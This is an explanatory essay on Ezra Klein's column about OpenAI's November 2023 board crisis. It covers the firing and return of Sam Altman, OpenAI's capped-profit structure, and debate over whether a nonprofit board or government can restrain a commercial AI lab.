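# Ezra Klein's "The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess" and whether a company board can restrain an AI lab

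## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the five days in November 2023

"The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess" is an opinion column by Ezra Klein, published in The New York Times on 22 November 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just agreed to take back Sam Altman, the chief executive its board had fired five days earlier. According to Klein's later spoken restatement and published discussion of the column, he argued that a nonprofit board could not restrain the lab once large commercial stakes had grown up around it.

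### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In their founding announcement, reprinted in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, they described the work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they chose a charity because they saw no feasible way to have the government fund the project and did not want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to build. They set out to raise $1 billion for it.

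Donations did not keep up with the cost of computing. Musk left the board in February 2018 and, according to Stratechery, stopped paying for OpenAI's operations. By early 2019 OpenAI's researchers had noticed that larger language models were better at predicting the next word. As Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* explains, they wanted to build a much bigger model, but a traditional nonprofit was unlikely to raise enough money.

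In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary under the charity's control. OpenAI expected to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and said that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI LP was a partnership. The charity ran the business as general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the returns but had no management role.

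OpenAI capped those returns. It negotiated the cap with each partner in advance, and limited first-round investors to 100 times the money they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and any return beyond that went to the charity. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. A cap of 100 times is generous and would limit payouts only if the company became enormously profitable, but OpenAI was planning for that case, expecting that if it succeeded it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

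Every investor and employee also signed a document accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Big purple boxes at the start of the paperwork highlighted this condition.

By 2023 the capped-profit business sat in a company called OpenAI Global, LLC, and the warning had become blunter. The operating agreement, which Stratechery quotes, provides that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one. OpenAI's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", as heise online's *Investments are donations* also describes. Aestas, LLC (2023), an OpenAI-linked company whose terms provide for members who work at OpenAI, also put mission ahead of profit at the start of its April 2023 agreement. These terms disclosed the risk to anyone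 who bought or earned a stake under them.

Two further rules protected the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. Investors were not entitled to board seats and had no vote on who the directors were. Confino (2023) points out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that they therefore could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. The charity's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone. This arrangement lasted, with changes of detail, until the October 2025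 restructuring described in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Legal control and practical control

Legal control is the power that charters, contracts and share rights give someone over a company. Practical control is the power to get a decision carried out, given what staff, funders and suppliers can do in response. The same people usually hold both, so the distinction rarely matters. In 2023, however, OpenAI's board had legal control but limited practical control.

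OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the for-profit company and owed its duty to the charity's mission. Microsoft, the largest backer, had almost no legal control. It had invested $1 billion after the 2019 reorganisation and agreed to another $10 billion in January 2023, and its total pledge came to as much as $13 billion. In return it received neither a board seat nor ordinary shares. Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft would instead take almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recouped its investment, up to a fixed cap. When British competition officials began looking at the partnership in December 2023, Microsoft replied that it owned no traditional stake and so could not be said to control OpenAI.

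That was fair as a statement about legal control, but Microsoft's practical position was much stronger. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Stratechery notes that Microsoft had either not yet paid much of the promised money or had granted it as credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, including the source code and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run). The licence excluded only artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. Confino called the power to withhold computing Microsoft's trump card. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI could on paper use Microsoft's first billion as it saw fit, but it needed further rounds of funding to keep operating, which gave Microsoft continuing leverage.

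OpenAI and Microsoft depended on each other. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into Windows, Office and many lesser products, and it was designing data centres and a chip around OpenAI's models. It had a great deal to lose from the board's decision but no vote on it.

### Who sat on the board

In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them employees and five from outside. Several outsiders later left, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who stepped down in March 2023. By that November the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Altman, president and board chairman Brockman, and chief scientist Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

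A majority of six is four, so the outsiders needed at least one insider's vote to dismiss Altman. Sutskever provided that vote, and he had also helped make the case for dismissal. In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors and not to the full board. According to the transcript, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he said he did this because he was having the discussions with the independent directors.

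### From the firing to the return

On Friday 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman in a video call. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in its responsibilities. The directors gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

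The announcement included a reminder that most of the board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity. Both points were true of the four remaining directors, but until that day independents had made up exactly half of the board.

Over the weekend OpenAI's executives and investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, led the investors' effort. Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters for talks on Sunday 19 November. Murati, whom the board had just promoted to chief executive, wanted to rehire him and Brockman. The directors refused to reinstate Altman. That night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

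Shortly before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to work in a new AI research group. Microsoft extended the offer to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had feared a mass departure and had wanted to hire the two men and keep them from starting a new company or going to Google. He described OpenAI during those days as "amateur city".

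The staff letter followed on Monday 20 November. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints it in full. The signatories accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and of never backing their allegations with written evidence. They said they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee. They would do so "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned and the company appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. For the new directors, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and former OpenAI director.

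Nearly 500 people had signed the letter when Neowin published it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

One accusation in the letter bears directly on the board's duty. The signatories wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This account of a private conversation comes from the directors' opponents, so the wording deserves some caution. But the remark is a defensible reading of OpenAI's own documents. In 2019 the company had said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would crowd out safety. A director who took that seriously could think that the mission might continue without the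 company.

Sutskever signed the letter too. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out. They were still legally secure because they were three of the four remaining directors, and no investor or employee could remove them. The Irish Times reported that venture investors were exploring legal action, without being able to specify what form it would take, and that the board was ready to test whether the staff would quit.

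Meanwhile, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who joined his company, and OpenAI customers who wanted a fallback contacted rival labs such as Anthropic and Cohere. Nadella said he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or Microsoft.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides reached an agreement in principle. By the early hours of Wednesday in New York, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) had reported Altman's return and the names of new directors. OpenAI completed the change on 29 November. Taylor became chairman of a three-person board, alongside the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only old director to keep a seat. Murati returned to her former post, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer at board meetings. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

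The signatories did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman returned to it at first, though Altman rejoined in March 2024, when three new directors also joined. The settlement changed the board's membership but left its formal powers intact. The charity still controlled the company, and its directors could still dismiss the chief executive.

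### What the company said the firing was not about

OpenAI's explanations were mostly denials. On Saturday 18 November Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) published the memo in full. Lightcap was reporting what executives had learned from conversations with the board, and he wrote that the announcement had surprised them all. Shear, whom the directors had appointed, also denied that they fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

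The most thorough account came from the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

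These denials are consistent with one another but not conclusive. The public has only the summary of the WilmerHale review, which OpenAI published after it had rehired Altman. Sutskever reportedly told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which is hard to reconcile with a mere failure of communication. Trust and safety are also hard to separate here. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If directors cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety, they have a safety problem, whether or not they disagree with him about any particular product.

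The dispute over Altman's candour continued in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit came to trial. Former directors and executives testified that he had been dishonest and had resisted the board's oversight. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The board's authority to remove Altman was less open to dispute. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

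## Klein's argument, premise by premise

Klein returned to the argument on his podcast on 1 December 2023, nine days after the column appeared. His guests were Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, and Casey Newton, the founder of the newsletter Platformer. A blog post, *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023), transcribes part of their exchange about OpenAI's board from the episode, The Ezra Klein Show's *A Lot Has Happened in A.I. Let’s Catch Up* (2023). The reconstruction below relies on that extract, and the column itself was not consulted. On this evidence, only the general thesis about the nonprofit board can be attributed to the column. The detailed steps and the concessions come from the podcast.

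### The argument in four steps

Klein did not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI gave a board without a financial stake the power to stop the company.
2. The board used that power.
3. The attempt failed, because the company could re-form at Microsoft and the board could not withstand the pressure.
4. So nobody can rely on a lab's internal structure to restrain it.

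The three premises stay close to what Klein said, but the conclusion is an inference from them. In the exchange, he used the episode to explain why he thought AI governance was getting worse, and he did not state a general rule about company structures.

The premise about the board's power is nearly right, but OpenAI's rules let a minority of directors hold a stake, so Klein's own phrase, a board with a "nonfinancial mission", is more exact. He also pointed out that Altman talked about the board's importance all the time. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, describe how Altman toured the world that year warning governments and the media about the dangers of AI, and presented the nonprofit structure as a safeguard against irresponsible AI development. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June. OpenAI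 was citing its board as a reason for outsiders to trust it, and the board's defeat weakened that assurance, whatever the directors' motives were.

It is less clear that the board used the power Klein had in mind. He described directors who could fire Altman or shut the company down. In November 2023 they only fired Altman, and they named a successor the same day. It is unknown whether they would have halted the company's research. Less than two months before the firing, Newton had asked Toner on stage whether she would stop OpenAI's work on AGI and move its staff to other projects. According to Platformer, she demurred, and Newton admitted that he had worded the question badly, making it sound as if she might close the whole company.

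The failed dismissal is still evidence about whether the board could have halted research. Replacing a chief executive is ordinary business for a board and takes one vote, whereas halting a research programme would need the staff's cooperation for as long as the halt lasted. Directors who could not sustain a dismissal would probably have had even more trouble sustaining a halt, unless the reason for it had persuaded the staff to support them.

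Klein wrote that the board failed either because the company could reconstitute itself at Microsoft or because the board could not withstand the pressure against it. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of an almost empty company. Instead, the directors gave way while the staff were still only threatening to leave, and Altman returned to the same company under the same charity.

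Newton reported in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* that, by holding out, the board also kept D'Angelo in his seat, won the outgoing directors a say in choosing the new ones, and secured an independent investigation. "It's not nothing," he wrote. Nobody had the legal power to remove the directors, so their opponents had to bargain with them. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad", though strictly the board could fire Altman but could not keep him out.

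### What Klein conceded

Klein conceded on the podcast that AI safety was not behind the dispute between Altman and the board, and he thought the directors had not acted on very strong grounds.

Both sides had told Klein that safety was not the cause, but he did not believe them at first because a disagreement over safety seemed so fundamental to a company like OpenAI. Other journalists still doubted this claim. The day before the podcast came out, Mathew Ingram described a rift over speed in the Columbia Journalism Review article *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). In the account he relayed, Altman wanted to raise as much money as possible to accelerate the research, and Toner wanted to go much more slowly. Toner had written an academic paper that Altman reportedly thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI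 staff. He allegedly tried to push her off the board, and she and Sutskever reportedly took this as evidence against him.

Even if all of that is accurate, a quarrel over a paper and a board seat is not a decision to stop a dangerous system. Toner later said that the quarrel came to a head in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman, and that years of distrust lay behind their decision. Reuters did report that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity, supposedly a model called Q* that could solve basic mathematics problems. According to Platformer, the board never received such a letter.

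Klein's concession therefore rules out the simplest version of the claim that safety lost to profit, in which directors tried to hold back a hazardous product and investors overruled them. It doesn't rule out a narrower version, which Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, put to California's attorney general in a letter about OpenAI's charitable status. The group said the directors' exact motive was unclear, but argued that the dismissal set off a fight between the nonprofit and the forces that put profit first, and that the for-profit side won. In this version, the board's authority lost to profit. The episode tested whether the directors had power, but not whether they would have recognised a dangerous system or used that power well against one.

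The directors' decision may have failed partly because their grounds for it were weak. A board's decision takes effect only if people carry it out, and people are more willing to do that when they have heard a good reason for it. Klein could admit that the grounds were weak and still be alarmed, because the failure is some evidence that the board could not restrain the company, whatever its reasons. Similarly, if a passenger pulls a train's emergency brake by mistake and the train keeps going, everyone on board learns that the brake does not work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a working brake stops the train regardless of why someone pulls it.

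*OpenAI #12*, a newsletter post written after more details had emerged, argues that Altman's conduct merited dismissal. Its main charge is that he lied to directors about what other directors had said in order to force one of them out. Altman has denied trying to deceive the board. If the charge is right, Klein was wrong to concede that the board's grounds were weak, and the board lost despite having a good case.

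That would make the defeat look worse for boards in general, though perhaps only a little. The staff and investors could respond only to the reasons they had been given, and the directors had given them almost none. Evidence that became public months later could not have changed anyone's mind in November 2023. The test of Klein's argument therefore depends on the reasons people could see at the time, which were thin on either account.

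### From one failure to a general rule

The outcome has at least two possible explanations. Boards like OpenAI's may lose every serious fight with the people who staff and fund the company, or they may lose only when they fail to give those people a convincing reason. Both explanations predict what happened, so we can't tell from this episode which is right. But the episode is strong evidence against the more comforting belief, encouraged by Altman's remarks, that legal control is enough by itself.

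The episode supports Klein's conclusion better as a claim that such boards are unreliable than as a claim that they must fail. A safeguard meant for emergencies may get only one chance to work, and this one failed the first time anyone used it. A board that wins only when it can persuade the staff is also much weaker than the one OpenAI's bylaws described, whose directors could act without warning or permission. Persuasion might also be hard in a real emergency, because the evidence that a system is dangerous could be technical and disputed, and many of the people judging it would stand to gain from carrying on.

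Roose suggested a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. On the podcast, he called the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic "weird", though not as a criticism. They were excited by AI but so frightened of it that they built elaborate safeguards against their own companies, which Mark Zuckerberg had not done when he started Facebook. Roose thought that kind of structure was now giving way to the demands of shareholder capitalism. Training large models takes so much money that a lab has to make concessions to its funders. He expected OpenAI to be run much more like a traditional technology company from then on.

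If Roose is right, other boards could face the same trouble as the four directors who fired Altman, since any lab at the frontier needs capital on this scale. His phrase "the powers of the shareholder" could mislead, though, because OpenAI's investors had no vote on its directors. Their power came from the money and computing that OpenAI would need next. The Harvard Law Review's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* says that Altman was reinstated because of pressure from both Microsoft and OpenAI's workforce, which it calls irreplaceable. The need for capital explains why a board will come under pressure, but it does not show that the pressure will always be too much to resist.

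Katharina Pistor, a law professor, drew on history to argue in Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again* that the affair was neither novel nor surprising, because capital usually wins when people have competing visions for an innovative product. That history supports the generalisation better than five days at one company can. But "usually" allows for exceptions, and a lab that wanted to restrain itself would need to know what they had in common.

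Newton was sadder about the outcome than Roose. He thought the unusual structures had helped the labs recruit, because so many people who work on AI are idealistic and do not want to make harmful things. He wanted people who take the dangers seriously to sit on company boards, and he said they had lost a lot of ground in the previous couple of weeks. But the idealists whom the structure had supposedly attracted were among the employees who threatened to leave unless the board resigned, which is awkward for his view. Newton had offered an explanation in Platformer during the crisis, writing that ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to its employees.

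Newton was less sure whether the board could have won. In the same column he wrote that it "was never going to win a fight" with Altman, even if it had explained itself well. A week later he wrote that the directors' silence had doomed them. The earlier judgement supports a general rule about such boards, while the later one suggests an avoidable mistake. Newton also imagined that an Altman without a cryptocurrency project, a new venture fund and a planned chip company could have managed the board's concerns while building the business. That is plausible, but a board has the power to dismiss a chief executive for the times when the two cannot work together, so Newton's scenario does not show that the structure works.

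Ben Thompson drew a different lesson from the same weekend. He wrote in Stratechery that it had destroyed the myth that anything other than a for-profit corporation is the right way to organise a company, and he called this loss necessary. Thompson and Klein agree that the arrangement failed, but Thompson thinks it was a mistake to attempt it, while Klein worries about what is left to restrain the lab.

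Klein was not sure that the new board would be weaker. He had heard the argument that more experienced directors could better stand up to Altman. But he also weighed the loss of Toner and McCauley and their views on AI safety. He said the new directors knew how to run companies and would be very interested in whether OpenAI made money, even if they cared about other things too. A board needs both the strength and the willingness to stop a lab, and Klein suspected that OpenAI had traded some of the willingness for strength.

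### Klein's later view

Klein already wanted government to restrain AI companies before OpenAI's board fired Altman, and the OpenAI affair gave him another reason. In July 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the sensible way to slow AI down was to make companies meet a standard before they could release a product. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a system arrives at its outputs. He said a strict enough requirement would rule out the major systems of the day, because their makers did not know how to satisfy it.

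By late 2025 Klein was describing a larger problem. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), an interview for the podcast The Last Invention, he discussed the alignment problem, which usually means the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. "The alignment problem is first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations," he said, rather than mainly a question of opaque algorithms. He argued that companies and states are competing with their rivals, and that each tries to win before it worries about what winning will mean for the human race.

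Klein thought that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cared quite deeply about the consequences, and he did not put this down to bad character. But he thought they could justify a great deal once they had persuaded themselves that being first mattered most, as their investors and regulators needed them to believe. In his 2023 argument, commercial pressure defeats directors who have already tried to act. His 2025 argument adds that this pressure also shapes what the people in charge believe, so they may never try.

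Competition between labs also limits what any one board can achieve, since a board that stopped its own lab would leave the others running. OpenAI's history offers some support for this. Platformer, drawing on reporting in The Atlantic, attributes the 2022 launch of ChatGPT more to fear that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot than to confidence that ChatGPT would benefit society.

The later argument also casts doubt on Klein's own remedy. He told his interviewer that policymakers describe three goals for AI: "make it fast, make it safe, make it ours". He said that the wish to stay ahead of China dominates in the United States, and that anything that conflicts with speed tends to get thrown out, even when it might make AI safer. He therefore doubted that a government would pull the fire alarm if its tests found something alarming. This is close to his complaint about OpenAI's board,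 but here the state holds the formal power. This claim is also harder to test, because it concerns whole markets and rivalries between countries, and a single board's victory or defeat would be little evidence for or against it.

Klein still wanted regulation, and he thought a society had to learn to regulate AI by starting with problems it could already see. He favoured oversight and testing of new systems, and strict rules on which AI products children may use. He argued that if politicians could not keep unregulated AI companies away from seven-year-olds, it was unhelpful to imagine they would work out a policy for existential risk.

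## Why the board lost: money, staff and suppliers, or its own mistakes

OpenAI's structure may have made the board's defeat inevitable, because the people the company depended on stood to lose too much money to accept the decision. It's also possible that the board could have won but lost through its own mistakes.

If the directors' conduct decided the outcome, people who knew their reasons should have been more willing to support the board than people who didn't. If the structure decided the outcome, knowing the reasons should have made little difference.

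### How companies drift from their missions

The structural explanation starts from a theory about companies with many shareholders. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that when shareholders care about more than money, a company should follow their wishes, partly because some harms are cheaper to avoid than to repair. For example, not burning coal is more efficient than scrubbing the pollution out of the air afterwards.

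They also explain why companies often fail to do this. "Amoral drift" is their term for the way market pressure leads companies to shed social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by running it in a "dirty" way. Each shareholder weighs the price against the social damage, but feels responsible for the damage only as far as their own decision affects the outcome. In a company with thousands of shareholders, one decision has almost no effect, so each shareholder feels almost no responsibility.

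As an invented example, a shareholder might gain $100 by selling to the bidder but be willing to give up $1,000 to prevent the damage. If the shareholder's decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of determining whether the bid succeeds, the damage counts for only 10 cents, so the shareholder sells. Others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if most of them would have preferred a clean company. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

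Whether the drift occurs depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, it occurs if they judge actions only by their consequences, unless something prevents hostile takeovers. Shareholders who followed Kant's rule, and acted only as they could want everyone to act, would not use the small effect of one vote as an excuse.

A founder who wants to prevent the drift can write the commitment into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal voting rights, or give control to an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI's structure was very close to the last of these. Its investors could not elect directors, and no bidder could buy control from them, so the theory in its original form gives little reason to expect OpenAI's board to lose.

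### Staff and suppliers with a stake in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, adapts the theory to AI companies. It argues that OpenAI guarded against shareholders but gave profit stakes to its staff and to the supplier it could not replace. It calls them superstakeholders, meaning employees or suppliers that a company cannot do without and that hold a large stake in its future profits. Superstakeholders can stop the company's work, while ordinary shareholders can only vote, sue or sell their shares.

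Salaried employees may lose their jobs if the company fails and gain little if it does very well, so they have reason to prefer caution, as does a supplier waiting to be paid. A share of the profits gives both a reason to accept more risk. OpenAI's researchers also had little to fear from failure, since other companies were eager to hire them. Microsoft had just as much leverage. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

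OpenAI had a reason to hand out these stakes. Young companies pay for scarce skills with shares in future profits because they rarely have enough cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. The harder someone is to replace, the larger the share they can demand, so the people best able to stop the company tend to be those with the most to gain from its growth.

The chapter illustrates the sums involved with a deal that closed in February 2024 and let employees sell shares to Thrive Capital. The share price valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter calls this a gain of "nearly 300%", but an increase of $51 billion on $29 billion is about 176 percent. The error may come from the fact that the new valuation is about 276 percent of the old one. If the number of shares stayed roughly the same, a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price had become worth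 about $2.76 million.

That deal closed three months after the firing, so it shows what the staff stood to gain but not what they knew in November. They already had reason to worry about their shares, though. While Altman was out, outside investors were pulling back from deals to buy employees' stakes and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

This is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that the motive decided the outcome. The chapter describes its account of the affair as speculative, and simple greed doesn't explain the staff's threat very well. Anyone who left for Microsoft would have put their OpenAI stake at risk, unless Microsoft made up the loss. The threat makes more financial sense if the staff expected the directors to give in, or thought the shares would be worthless without Altman. The staff could also have made the threat out of loyalty to Altman.

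The chapter also suggests that OpenAI's structure made a misjudgement more likely. The nonprofit board had no shareholders to answer to and was far removed from daily work, so it may not have foreseen how employees and Microsoft would react. Sutskever's sworn deposition partly supports this, since he said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. But he worked at OpenAI every day and still misjudged them, so distance from the staff cannot be the whole explanation.

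### Paying people to be careful

If profit stakes are the problem, a company could change what it pays people for. The chapter considers performance share units, which deliver a variable number of shares at the end of a period, typically three years. Employees and executives would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not.

The chapter raises two objections to its own proposal. First, safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great influence over everyone's pay. A board that was itself drifting could not be trusted with that job, and the chapter suggests an outside referee instead, such as Anthropic's trust. Second, a company might discover a biased model or a copyright violation within three years, but some dangers could take decades to appear, and few recruits would accept shares that they could not collect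 until then.

A company could also raise money through special kinds of debt and pay people in cash. With a corporate social responsibility bond, the company does not have to repay the lender if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both make drifting from the mission expensive for existing shareholders, because repaying the bonds reduces profits and issuing new shares dilutes the old ones.

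Lenders would be hard to find. A private startup cannot sell this debt to the general public, and only some wealthy individuals and institutions would accept worse terms for the sake of a mission. OpenAI's early fundraising suggests that this problem is serious. According to Katharina Pistor in Project Syndicate, the charity raised only $130 million in three years, against its goal of $1 billion.

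Even a company that solved these problems would compete with others that had not tried. Researchers who doubt the dangers could take better pay elsewhere, and investors who doubt them could seek higher returns. The chapter therefore concludes that people who think AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private companies.

### Whether capital always wins

Pistor thinks Microsoft was less interested in dividends than in OpenAI's products and the people who made them. If so, OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did little to weaken Microsoft's interest in the outcome. A company that has built products on a lab's technology has a reason to keep the lab running even if it never receives a payout.

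Pistor's examples include BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which predicted a "tectonic shift" towards sustainable investing in 2022 but later downgraded climate change to a risk factor. Banks create most of the money in circulation and rely on governments to rescue them in a crisis, yet few governments have reasserted control because they fear that capital will leave. Pistor argues that if states cannot resist this pressure, a small charity had no chance of doing so.

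The comparison with banks is better than the one with BlackRock. BlackRock had no independent board with a duty to the climate, so its retreat is weak evidence of whether such a board could have held out. Governments have formal authority over banks and hesitate to use it because they depend on the banks, much as OpenAI's board depended on Microsoft. But governments sometimes regulate banks against the banks' wishes, and Pistor's examples are all cases in which capital won.

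The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on beliefs, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI’s drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (2023) that disruption and uncontrolled growth have become a religion in the technology industry. Venture capital rewards the fastest-growing companies even when they lose huge sums, which Acemoglu and Johnson say does not follow the logic of an ordinary capitalist market. OpenAI did not need traditional venture capitalists because Microsoft had taken their place.

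If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, changing how OpenAI paid its staff would not have been enough, because many people in the industry would still have wanted to move as fast as possible. But the two also assumed that the directors had most likely acted out of concern about Altman's commercial emphasis and the rush to build new models. Later testimony points mainly to doubts about his honesty. One reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *OpenAI Is Now Unambiguously Profit-Driven, And That’s A Good Thing*, agrees that OpenAI and Microsoft were probably putting profit first but welcomes the change.

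Some evidence suggests that such boards are not bound to lose. Foundations control companies in many European countries, and according to the Harvard chapter, researchers have found these companies relatively successful and apparently valuable to society. Nonprofit control can therefore coexist with a profitable business, though few of these companies are likely to depend on one supplier and a few hundred scarce specialists, as OpenAI did.

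### The directors' silence

A month after the firing, Fortune (2023) still described the board's reasons as vague. Zvi Mowshowitz (*OpenAI #12*) had pieced together an account of the affair as the settlement was reached in November 2023. He thought the directors could have given many reasonable explanations and had "utterly failed" to communicate them. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed chief executive, could not get a full explanation. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody would ever know whether a better explanation would have won over enough of the staff.

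He suggested at the time that the directors kept quiet because they had no single decisive example. People often judge ten small pieces of evidence by the weakest one instead of adding them up. By 2025 he had another explanation, drawn from Keach Hagey's reporting in The Wall Street Journal. Much of the directors' information had come from Murati, and they were trying to protect her. They were also counting on her support, but they asked her to replace Altman without telling her why they had fired him. She turned against the board, and the employees backed Altman.

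This seems to have been the directors' most damaging mistake. Only Murati, as the new chief executive, could have told the staff that the decision was justified. Toner later testified that Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

The board's secrecy before the vote is easier to defend than its silence afterward. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not send his memo to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. If he was right, the directors could not have consulted widely without losing their chance to act. But that doesn't explain why they stayed silent after Friday, when Altman already knew he had been fired. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

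Altman made mistakes too. By Mowshowitz's count, the board once had nine members, and five of them, not counting Sutskever, were loyal to Altman. Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting until the board's majority was not obviously friendly to Altman, and that removing Altman had not seemed feasible before then. The directors' chance to act therefore depended on departures that Altman could have offset by appointing new allies.

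Mowshowitz thought the directors had botched the firing, but in 2025 he objected to treating the affair as a story about their incompetence, because they had left and Altman was still in charge. He also thought Altman had been willing to destroy OpenAI to get it back, while the board was not willing to let that happen. That gave Altman an advantage that didn't depend on how well anyone explained themselves.

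Toner tried to resist that pressure. According to Sutskever's deposition, she made the remark about destroying the company that appears in the staff letter, in response to executives who had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. She was therefore answering their argument, not proposing to close the company.

Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defended the directors' decision but not everything they did. In *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023), she argues that a nonprofit board must act if it believes the chief executive is not fulfilling the mission, even if investors would prefer a faster approach. But directors must also look after the organisation's assets, and OpenAI could not do research if most of its staff left or its funding ran out, so the directors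 had reason to plan for the reaction before they voted.

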